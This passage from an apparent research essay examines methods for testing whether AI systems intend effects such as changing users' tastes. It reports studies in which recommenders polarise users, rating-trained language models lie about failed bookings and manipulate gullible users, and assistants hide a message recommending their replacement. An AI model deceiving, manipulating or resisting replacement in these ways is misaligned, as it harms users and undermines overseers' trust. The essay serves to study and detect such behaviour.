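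The model picked the even number in 94% of the test lists when given the control examples, and in none of the same lists when given the ambiguous ones. A tester who meant the even-number rule and had only the ambiguous version might conclude that the model could not recognise even numbers. The control result rules that out and shows that the model failed because of the rule the ambiguous examples suggested to it.

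### Ward and colleagues' tests of GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also applied their definition to GPT-4. They added to the prompt a sentence that guaranteed some outcome, then checked whether the meaning of the reply changed. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models have replaced it, so these demonstrations are more useful as examples of the method than as evidence about current systems.

In one demonstration, a user who thought they were having a heart attack asked GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended a regular-strength tablet, provided the user was not allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

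That reading is plausible, but the extra sentence both guarantees help and mentions professionals, and a model trained to be cautious about medical questions might answer more freely just because professionals are involved. A useful control would mention a professional without guaranteeing help, for example by saying that a nurse lives next door but nobody has called her. If GPT-4 then recommended aspirin, the change of advice would not show that it had been trying to get the user to a doctor.

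The second demonstration includes a control of this kind. The researchers told GPT-4 that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed that it was a good choice. If the user had suggested an apple, it kept hinting. Both suggestions change the prompt by about the same amount, so a reaction to any mention of fruit can't easily explain the different replies.

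In a variant, the researchers told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey" and, once the user had said it, towards "banana", as we would expect if it were treating "monkey" as a means. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the means, so the test shows that GPT-4 could act on a stated plan and gives little evidence about what it would pursue without one.

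The translation case described earlier, in which GPT-4 refused once the user claimed to know how to make the explosive, is harder to interpret. If GPT-4 had not recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, it did not intend to teach the user anything dangerous. Ward and colleagues say the original translation may have been intentional if GPT-4 had recognised the instructions from the start and the extra sentence only made it more cautious. On either reading, the user's existing knowledge was not the reason for the refusal. An experimenter could check this by naming the explosive without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the user's claim would not be needed to explain the refusal.

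### Separating purpose from error

A false answer can also have several explanations. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time, the system trades and hides it. An observer who looked only at those cases would see deception, but nothing in the system selects the false report because it misleads anyone.

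Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a single false answer might be due to chance. Shkolnikov recommends looking at the scores the model gives to the possible answers before one is chosen. If the truthful answer has the higher score, the false one is poor evidence that the model preferred to mislead. Similarly, if a recommender picks items at random according to their scores, one recommendation of the series would not show that the network favoured it.

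Even a consistent preference for a false answer might reflect confusion. Shkolnikov compares two kinds of error in a simulated stock-trading task. A model that made an illegal trade can protect its gains by denying it, whereas a model that did not trade gains nothing by saying it did. If the advantage of misleading affects the answers, the model should make the first error more often.

This comparison can be misleading on its own, because a model that denied trading out of habit would make the first error every time and the second never, even if it attached no value to the gains. Shkolnikov therefore treats it as stronger evidence if the model's preference changes with the advantage it could get from misleading the recipient. One way to test this is to vary what the recipient knows, for example by telling the model that the manager has already seen the trading records. A deceptive answer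 could then no longer mislead the manager, but a model that denies trading out of habit would still deny it.

In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the mechanism that observers might have assumed. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model preferred a deceptive answer. Shkolnikov notes that even this does not show where the strategy came from. The model might have learned it from human text or taken it from a role in the prompt, which is where GPT-4's interest in bananas came from.

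The same paper warns against asking a model what it had been planning. Suppose a model secretly picks a number from 1 to 10, answers "DONE", and later names its number. If every step before the final answer is deterministic, repeated games are identical up to that point. Yet the model may name 7 in one game and 3 in another. The difference must have arisen as it answered, so the model cannot be reporting a choice it made earlier in that game. A recommender that could talk might likewise construct a reason for choosing the series only when someone asked.

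### A recommender that polarises its users

In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, the recommendations that influence users differ from the ones that suit them. A recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward of 1 for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Showing this user a right-wing article makes them more polarised, which multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The simulation caps these chances at 75%.

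The researchers trained a recommender by Q-learning and tested it for 10,000 rounds on each of five users. With left-wing users, it tried centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of each round. It then showed mainly right-wing articles for about a quarter of the round, although these users seldom clicked on them, and mainly left-wing articles after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The pattern also appeared with users who were not part of its training.

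Here the change in the user looks like a means to more clicks. Showing a strongly left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. With 20 left-wing articles still to come, the recommender recovers that loss if the user's chance of clicking on them rises by about 4% of its current value. Without the polarisation, the early right-wing articles would be a poor choice. The recommender in the running example never has to give up clicks like this, because its series suits users' tastes while changing them.

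A recommender might also show unpopular articles to find out what a user likes. The centrist user provides some evidence against that explanation, because recommendations could not polarise this user and the recommender mostly kept to the user's initial preferences. But the centrist also had different tastes from the start, so a left-wing user whom recommendations could not polarise would make a cleaner comparison.

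Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploiting users' malleability by whether the same learning process would have produced a different policy if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Testing this directly would mean retraining the recommender without that effect, but their evidence comes from the phases of the learned policy and the contrast with the centrist. Retraining would in any case test the learning process rather than the trained policy. A frozen copy of the recommender receives only counts of past recommendations and clicks, so if polarisation suddenly stopped working, the only sign in its input would be fewer clicks than expected.

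The researchers also tried a simple alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the round, then sticks to whichever source has done best. It earned about as much as the learned policy, yet repeated training kept producing the polarising policy. They conclude that safer policies with similar rewards exist. But a left-wing user who is shown ten random articles will see about three right-wing ones, so some of the alternative's reward must also come from polarisation. Its score therefore doesn't measure what a recommender could earn without influencing anyone.

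### Language models trained on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training. In each round, they reinforced the replies in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged those in the lowest-rated sixteenth. Harmful behaviour developed within a few rounds, and also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

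The four settings differ in whether a change in the user could have helped the model to get a good rating.

| Setting | What the model learned | Could a change in the user lead to a better rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | To encourage harmful habits | Not through later behaviour; the conversation ends after one reply |
| Political questions | To agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme | Not through later behaviour, for the same reason |
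| Booking assistance | To lie about failed bookings or talk users out of booking | Yes, through a false belief or a change of plan |
| Action advice | To nudge users towards harmful actions | Yes, through what the user does next |

In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. If a real user then gambled more, the gambling would be a by-product, because the user had already given the rating. In the booking setting, the user could not see that the booking tool had failed. A lie earned a good rating by making the user believe the booking had succeeded, so the false belief was a means of getting the rating.

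The action-advice setting is the closest to the running example. Simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model's reward was their average rating over the whole conversation. The simulation gave users who tried it a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The model could therefore raise later ratings by changing what users did, but an encouraging reply might also please them immediately. The experiment did not separate these two routes. A further experiment could do so by training a new model with users who take the action at random, whatever the model says. If that model still learned to encourage harm, immediate approval would be enough to produce the behaviour. Llama also gave some problematic advice in this setting before any training on ratings, so the ratings cannot explain all of it.

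In the booking setting, Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This blocked one route to reward, because the model no longer learned to lie about bookings. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, which an observer who checked only for lies would have missed.

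Even when only 2% of therapy users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Those users' profiles described them as gullible or overdependent. In another version, the users who rewarded harmful replies could be identified only by their favourite colour, which was red instead of blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster in that version than it had with gullible users. Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to influence, so the model needed only a cue that predicted ratings to target people, and did not have to detect weakness.

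When the opening message gave no sign of whether a user rewarded harm, the model had to learn this from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and in 20% of conversations with those who did not.

Williams and colleagues also let a model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, and often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive for that purpose. The researchers are cautious about taking this reasoning literally, as evidence of intent, because such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. They found that training on ratings had distorted the reasoning to justify the rewarded behaviour, even though the model had not written out any reasoning during training.

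Williams and colleagues describe the models as having learned to game users' feedback, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the lasting change in tastes that Shift represents. Carroll and colleagues had pointed out that a system optimised over many steps has more opportunity to change people. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to 10 steps, but training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to the limits of their training method and expect longer-term manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

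### Varying several motives at once

A factorial experiment varies several conditions independently, so that each occurs both with and without the others. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such study discussed here, *Propensity Inference*, which tested 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces and collected more than 600,000 samples. In each workplace, the model could do something its users would disapprove of. In one, an assistant sorting a chief executive's messages could hide one recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

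The researchers varied 12 factors. Six were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing its goals. These included whether the model had a goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, whether someone threatened to replace or restrict the model, and whether the disapproved action would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or consult people.

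One form of blocking test varies whether the action would work. A model that interferes with a shutdown might be trying to preserve itself, or it might be prone to interfering with whatever people have set up. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that comparing cases where interference can and cannot change the outcome gives direct evidence on self-preservation. Varying the threat helps with another ambiguity, which arises because researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves. A model that someone could push into almost any behaviour may have no particular interest in its own survival.

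Strategic and non-strategic factors predicted the behaviour about equally well. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict with that goal, telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. Neither the threat of replacement nor the chance of success was among them, which makes self-preservation a less convincing general explanation, although it could still explain individual cases. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, though this varied a lot between models, and the overall importance of strategic factors showed no trend with capability.

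These figures describe each factor's effect across all combinations of the others, so they don't show whether two factors are redundant. Suppose either a goal conflict or a threat alone is enough to make a model misbehave. When the model faces both, removing one changes nothing, just as blocking one of the recommender's two routes changes nothing. Detecting this pattern requires comparing all four combinations of the two factors being present or absent.

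Järviniemi and colleagues' regression adds a separate contribution from each factor and has no term for combinations of factors. It expresses effects as odds ratios, where an odds ratio of 2 means that a factor roughly doubles the rate of a rare behaviour. The next table shows the same kind of regression applied to two invented models, with equal numbers of samples in each situation.

| Situation | Misbehaviour if either motive is enough | Misbehaviour if both motives are needed |
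|---|---|---|
| Neither motive | 10% | 10% |
| Goal conflict only | 90% | 10% |
| Threat only | 90% | 10% |
| Both motives | 90% | 90% |
| Estimated odds ratio for each motive | 19 | 19 |

The two models have identical estimated effects, although removing one motive from the last situation would leave the first model's behaviour unchanged and almost stop the second's. Adding a term for the combination of goal conflict and threat would distinguish the models. Järviniemi and colleagues sampled the factors independently and published their transcripts, so other researchers could fit such a term. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses a smaller design that could also support such a term. It crosses an instruction to be truthful or to appease the user with four features of the user's wording, and runs all 32 combinations on the same questions.

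The way researchers build scenarios can also create a false effect. The models in Järviniemi and colleagues' study almost never misbehaved at first, so the researchers changed the scenarios until they did. Suppose someone does this using only versions that contain a threat, stops when the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat never mattered, because the researcher selected a version in which the rate happened to be high. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. Anyone adjusting a simulated recommender until it changes users' tastes would need a similar precaution before removing one of the causal routes to reward.

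## Looking for the intended effect inside the network

Behaviour alone often cannot show whether a recommender that keeps showing the series is acting out of habit or has failed to detect the experimenter's change. Someone with access to the network can examine its *activations*, the numbers it computes between receiving a user's profile and choosing an item. They can then ask whether the network predicts, before choosing, that the series will change the user's tastes, and whether changing that prediction changes the choice.

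### Training a probe for predicted Shift

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total indicates that the property is present.

Suppose the recommender scores each item separately and picks the highest-scoring one. To look for predicted Shift, the experimenter records the network's activations while it scores an item for a user, notes whether that item would actually change the user's tastes, and trains the probe to predict whether it would from the activations.

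Such a probe can be accurate without detecting any prediction of Shift. Suppose half the records come from the series and half from the neutral item. In the noisy version, a probe that detects only which item the network is scoring will be right 90% of the time, because the neutral item never changes tastes and the series does so for 80% of users. In the plain version it will always be right, and so will a probe that detects Match. Testing the probe on the documentary *b* and item *c* separates these possibilities, provided the network has learned what those items do. A probe for Shift should respond to *c* and not to *b*, whereas one that has instead learned to detect Match will do the opposite.

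A probe might also compute the answer from clues in the user's profile that the network never combines. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by training similar probes on the raw input. If a probe does much better with the activations than with the input, the network has probably combined the clues. The experimenter should also read the activations from layers before the item scores, since a prediction that forms after the choice cannot have influenced it.

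### Changing the prediction

The probe's weights also provide a way to alter the prediction. *Steering* means adding a chosen vector to a network's activations while it runs. If *g* is the list of activations and *w* the list of weights, adding a multiple of *w* to *g* pushes the network towards predicting that the item will change tastes. To erase such a prediction, the experimenter can replace *g* with

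*g* − ((*w*·*g* − *k*) / (*w*·*w*)) *w*

where *k* is the probe's usual total for items that leave tastes alone. The probe's total for the new activations is exactly *k*.

Erasing predicted Shift from the series is an internal version of the blocking test, and adding it to the neutral item is an internal version of the guarantee test.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The probe cannot detect Shift | The network does not predict Shift, or does so in a form the probe cannot read |
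| The probe detects Shift, but changing the prediction never changes the choice, even with Match erased | The prediction does not affect the choice, or the network uses another copy of it |
| Erasing Shift alone makes the network choose the neutral item | Shift is necessary for the choice |
| Erasing Shift or Match alone changes nothing, but erasing both makes the network choose the neutral item | Both are reasons for the choice |
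| Adding Shift to the neutral item makes the network choose it | Shift would be a sufficient reason |

This method doesn't require finding a user whose tastes changed without the series. It works whether or not the network would have detected a change in its input, because the experimenter changes the prediction itself. It can also identify the network described earlier that predicts changes in taste only to forecast traffic.

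The main risk is that *w* encodes something besides Shift. If adding *w* also raised the network's estimate of an item's popularity, the neutral item could win for that reason instead. The experimenter should check that steering does not change the Match probe's output, and compare the effect of *w* with that of random vectors of the same length.

### Predictions that a network does not use

A successful probe shows that activations contain some information, but the network may never use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future outputs, but producing them requires no planning.

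Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a real case of unused information. They gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes on the activations at the line break, before the models wrote the second line. In the largest models of three families, the probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from later positions.

They then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For example, they copied the activations at the line break from a run whose first line ended in "fear" into one whose first line ended in "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, patching the best single layer made the second line fit the new rhyme 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Patching the last word of the first line did work in those models, so they were still getting the rhyme from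 that word as they wrote the second line. Information about the rhyme may have reached the line break simply because attention at that position draws on earlier words.

A recommender's activations could contain Shift in the same way. Anything in a user's profile that helps predict what the user will like may also help predict how their tastes will change, and both could show up in the activations even if only Match affects the choice.

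### Networks that act on predicted outcomes

Bush and colleagues partly answered Ashton's doubt about whether model-free learning involves any forecast of outcomes. They studied an agent that had learned the puzzle game Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Using probes on the agent's activations, the researchers could predict which squares it would step on later and which way it would push each box. These predictions formed connected routes, and they became more accurate when the agent was made to wait before moving. Sometimes the agent appeared to try a route, find that it was blocked, and replace it.

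The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. They steered the activations towards "never" on the squares of the short route and towards the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent walked the long route in 90–99% of attempts and pushed a box along the long route in 56–81%. With random vectors, the rates were 28–34% and 4–32%. The predictions therefore affect what the agent does. But no action in the experiment had two useful effects, so the experiment does not show how to tell which of two effects an agent intends.

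Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found something closer to an intended outcome in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". They examined it using a second model that approximates the first with more interpretable units, called *features*. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. These interventions changed the last word only if they applied them at the line break.

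The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them also changed that part of the line. Across 25 other poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and that the examples they present are successes.

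The "habit" result also shows how redundancy can mislead an experimenter. "Habit" and "rabbit" both rhyme with "grab it", so someone who checked only whether the poem still rhymed would have concluded that the plan to write "rabbit" had no effect. Checking which word the model wrote revealed the effect. When the recommender can choose only between the series and the neutral item, we can't get that kind of detail from its choice, but we might get it from the score it gives each item.

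Hanna and Ameisen distinguish *forward planning*, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to write that word, from *backward planning*, in which the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", Qwen-3 models with 14 billion parameters have features for "accountant" that help to produce "an" instead of "a". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. In couplets, steering the larger models towards a new rhyme changed the last word in about 40% of cases, but the words before it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. A network's representation of an outcome can therefore help bring it about even if the network doesn't choose its earlier steps for that purpose. To show that the recommender aims at Shift, an experimenter has to show that predicted Shift affects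 which item it picks.

### When other parts of the network compensate

Erasing a representation can also fail to change the choice because of redundancy. Suppose a recommender that seeks only Shift stores two copies of its prediction, and either copy is enough to make it choose the series. Erasing one copy does not change the choice, so the recommender appears not to seek Shift.

Researchers first encountered this kind of problem with *ablation*, which disables a component by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its output for some other input. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated one attention layer, which carries information between words, a later attention layer often did more to promote the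 model's preferred answer. Other late layers, which normally suppress that answer, suppressed it less.

In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the score that the answer would otherwise have lost, so only about 30% of the loss was visible in the final output. At layer 23 of 32, where the pattern was clearest, compensation explained 92% of the variation in how later layers changed. Earlier researchers had suspected that networks learn to compensate because of *dropout*, a training technique that switches parts off at random, but this model was trained without it.

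McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the layer that produced the effect in the intact network or to the layers that compensated when it was ablated, and suggest using Halpern's account of actual causation to answer. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the distinction between joint causes, or overdetermination, and backups to networks. Ablating a main component reveals its backup, but ablating one of two joint causes doesn't show where to look next. Mueller's example of joint causes is a pair of neurons, one for geographical terms and one for political terms, that each push a model towards naming a country.

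Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so ablating one still makes some difference. But he disagrees that researchers can safely miss a few components, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Researchers would then systematically miss the more redundantly stored kinds.

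When a network compensates for an ablation, the compensating influence may have been active all along, rather than coming from a backup that switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened a signal in four models that were judging whether statements were true. A backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal had weakened enough, then rise. Instead, 68 of the 81 internal directions they tested responded roughly linearly. Of these, 52 were *counterweights*, which pushed less against the model's answer, or more in favour of it, as the signal weakened.

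Gradually weakening a prediction would also help in testing the recommender, although a straight line would not necessarily indicate a counterweight. If the network correctly estimates returns in the noisy version, Shift adds 0.8 × (1 − *p*) to the estimate, where *p* is the predicted probability of Match. As the experimenter lowers *p* from 0.9 to 0, Shift's contribution should rise steadily from 0.08 to 0.80, whereas a network that ignored Shift would show no rise. These two values are Shift's total and pure effects, measured inside the network instead of among users.

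### Removing and restoring components

Experimenters can restore components as well as ablate them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers a component that becomes active if either of two others is active. Corrupting one input at a time in a normal run misses both, just as blocking one route at a time does. Restoring one input at a time in a run where both are corrupted finds both, because either one brings the output back. If the component needs both inputs, corrupting them one at a time finds both and restoring them one at a time finds neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) generalises the result, so an experimenter who does not know how the components combine needs both procedures. Mueller likewise recommends activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones.

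Another remedy is to ablate components together, but *n* components have 2ⁿ subsets. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, in the language model GPT-2 small. The model's full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing only pairs would take 10,296 experiments and could miss a group of three heads in which any one is enough to produce the behavior.

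Ma and Rui narrowed the search to heads that strongly connected the line break to the rhyming word. In Gemma-3-27B, patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the top three had almost none. Patching the top five switched the second line to the new rhyme 46% of the time, or 57% in a stricter version that isolated the route from the rhyming word. The remaining heads may have kept supplying the old rhyme until enough of them were patched. Patching more than five did not improve the result.

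*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that requires less computation when an experimenter already knows the main components. The test case is GPT-2 small completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Ablating the three attention heads that most promote "Mary" lowers its lead over "John" from 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

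Gong and colleagues' method ablates each candidate head twice, once with the main heads intact and once with them removed, and ranks the candidates by how much their effect grows. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the main components are removed.

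Components that look like backups still need this check. In the same kind of task, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined four heads whose interaction with the rest of the network suggested redundancy. Each had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working.

In the recommender, the probe for Match identifies the known component. The experimenter erases Match, then checks whether erasing Shift matters more than it did before. Two predictions give only four combinations to test. The search takes a lot of computation only if the network spreads each prediction over many components. After erasing Shift, the experimenter can train a new probe on later layers. If the new probe still detects Shift, the network may have another copy, and the recommender's choice does not yet show whether Shift matters.

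### Reasoning that the network writes down

A recommender built on a language model might write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before choosing. The reasoning could say that the series suits the user's love of crime drama and never mention changing their tastes. This omission would be only weak evidence against an intention to change them, since a chain of thought often leaves out factors that influenced the model's choice.

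*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer into the prompt. Models often used the hint without mentioning it, and sometimes kept reasoning long after settling on an answer. The written steps tended to be more reliable when the model needed them to solve the task. Choosing between two programmes probably does not require written steps, so this finding gives little reason to trust a recommender's written reasoning.

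The results also vary between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones when the prompt hinted at the user's opinion. But it reports that written reasoning is often unfaithful in more natural settings.

Some of this evidence depends on a form of the blocking test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or inserted errors, found that the answer often stayed the same, and concluded that it had not depended on the written steps. But another written reason may have been enough on its own to produce the answer, which weakens that inference. Experiments with hints avoid this problem when adding the hint changes the answer, because the change shows that the hint had an effect.

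Looking inside the network can show whether a model's written account of its reasoning is accurate. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude explained that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Internally, one path had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted answer. However, its account of finding the square root of 0.64 matched what the researchers saw inside the network.

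Wang, He and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of comparison in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. They trace how ideas emerge and move through a model's layers as it writes each word, then train a classifier on those traces to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

Researchers can also train a system to describe a network's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this training scores descriptions by how well the activations can be reconstructed from them, not by how well they explain the network's answer. A description that mentioned changing the user's tastes would therefore be the same kind of evidence as a successful probe. The experimenter would still have to erase that prediction, with and without Match, and see which item the recommender chose.

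## Deciding what the evidence allows one to conclude

Knowing which item the recommender chose in each test is not enough to decide how to describe what it was doing. When the series has two useful effects, "it is trying to change people's tastes" could mean several things, each requiring different evidence.

### Six possible conclusions

The table lists six conclusions an assessor might report about Shift, assuming that the network can detect each block or that the experimenter changed the network's internal prediction instead.

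| Conclusion about Shift | Results that support it |
|---|---|
| Necessary to the choice | Blocking Shift alone makes the policy drop the series |
| Sufficient for the choice | The policy keeps the series when Match is blocked, but drops it when both are |
| One of several aims | Blocking Shift changes the choice in at least one condition of Match, and the reverse is also true |
| A backup | As for a sufficient effect, but Shift adds nothing while Match works |
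| A side effect | Blocking Match makes the policy drop the series, and blocking Shift never changes the choice |
| Undecided | The policy never responds, or may have responded to something else |

These conclusions can overlap. Shift is both necessary and sufficient for the Shift-seeker, while for the return-seeker it is sufficient and one of several aims. None of the six conclusions measures how responsible Shift was for bringing users back, and each holds only for the alternatives and the penalty used in the test.

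If Shift is one of several aims, guarantees show whether the policy values changed tastes in their own right, as the both-valuer does, or only as a means to a return visit, as the return-seeker does.

A backup is harder to identify, because a return-seeker makes the same choices whether Shift works alongside Match or only when Match fails. Visit times can show which of these happens among users. An experimenter can test whether the policy treats Shift as a backup by offering it the series and the documentary *b*, then raising the charge for the series until the policy switches. In the noisy version, the return-seeker will accept an extra charge of up to 0.08. If Match fails for only one user in a thousand, that limit falls to 0.0008. The both-valuer's limit is 0.40 in either case (0.5 for each change in tastes, times 0.8). A limit that shrinks as Match becomes more reliable suggests that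 the policy treats Shift as a backup.

If Shift is a side effect, the assessor should also say whether the network predicted it. A probe may detect a prediction that tastes will change, even though that prediction has no influence on the choice when Match is present or when it is erased. In that case, Shift is a foreseen side effect, which can matter for blame.

### Aiming at two targets

A return-seeker has two ways to succeed and needs only one. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes someone in a similar position who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to guide a missile into a target in each. Hitting either target earns a reward. The player knows the games are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit, so hitting both is impossible. But each target is hard to hit, and trying for both gives the best chance of hitting one.

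Suppose the player hits target 1. Bratman thinks the player hit it intentionally, because the player wanted to hit it, tried to, and succeeded through skill. But he denies that the player intended to hit it. He argues that intentions help people coordinate their plans, so a rational person must believe it possible to carry out all their intentions together. Someone who intended to hit each target while knowing that they could not hit both would be irrational, but the player is not. Since the player has the same attitude to both targets, Bratman concludes that the player intends to hit neither, though the player may intend to *try* to hit each.

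*An alternative norm of intention consistency* (Núñez, 2020) notes that some philosophers hold that trying to do something implies intending to do it, or that having a goal just is having an intention. On those views, the player rationally intends to hit each target, so Bratman's requirement is too strong. Núñez formulates a weaker requirement that such philosophers could accept, which forbids intending something if you believe that *intending* it would prevent another thing you intend. The player doubts that they will hit target 1, so intending to hit it does not rule out hitting target 2. If target 1 were so easy that intending to hit it guaranteed success, the weaker requirement would forbid intending to hit both.

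Bratman's argument does not rule out that the recommender intends both effects, because Match and Shift can occur together. In a more relevant variation of his example, someone with one gun and only enough skill to shoot towards a pair of targets happens to hit target 1. Bratman accepts that this person may have intentionally hit one of the two targets without intentionally hitting target 1. In the video games, by contrast, each target separately guides the player's attempt to hit it.

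A recommender that picks one series with two effects looks more like the person with one gun. To test whether Shift separately guides its choice, an experimenter could give it several series to choose from that suit users equally well but differ in how much they change users' tastes. If the recommender consistently picks the one that changes tastes most, Shift is probably guiding its choice.

Ward and colleagues' definition leads to a different conclusion about the video games. If playing carries no penalty and the alternative is not to play, the player intentionally hits target 1 in the settings where that shot succeeds, and target 2 in the settings where the shot at target 2 succeeds. No setting contains both hits, so the two intentions never conflict. The disagreement is partly about which kind of intention is meant. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, and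 distinguish it from intentions for the future, which are Bratman's starting point. Evidence that satisfies their definition can support the claim that a recommender shows the series to change tastes, but it does not show that the recommender has a plan to keep changing them.

### Acting because an effect will occur

An effect might also be necessary to a choice without being intended. Frances Kamm argues for this with her Party Case, discussed in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008). The hosts want to have fun but would not give a party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help. According to Kamm, the hosts give the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel indebted. She therefore rejects the blocking test's inference that an effect was intended if someone would not have acted without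 it.

The guarantee test gives the same answer as Kamm here. Suppose the fun is worth 10 and the mess is worth −15 unless the friends clear it up. The party is worth 10 with their help and −5 without it, so the hosts would not hold it if their friends would not feel indebted. But if the friends were going to feel indebted anyway, staying at home would still be worth 0. If the fun were guaranteed, staying at home would be worth 10, as much as the party. The hosts therefore intend the fun and not the indebtedness.

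A recommender could have the same structure. Suppose the series suits users but makes them so tired of crime drama that they would cancel their subscriptions if it didn't also give them a taste for something else. New tastes alone would not bring users back. A return-seeker would drop the series if Shift were blocked, so Shift is necessary. But if Match is guaranteed, the neutral item is good enough without Shift, because it doesn't tire anyone. An assessor who finds that Shift is necessary should therefore run the guarantee test before calling Shift an aim.

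Kamm used her distinction to defend diverting a trolley onto a loop where hitting one person stops it from killing five. She says the aim is to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, and that hitting the person on the loop only prevents it from coming round and hitting them from behind. Liao replies that the aim is surely to stop the trolley from hitting the five at all, so hitting the person is a means to that aim.

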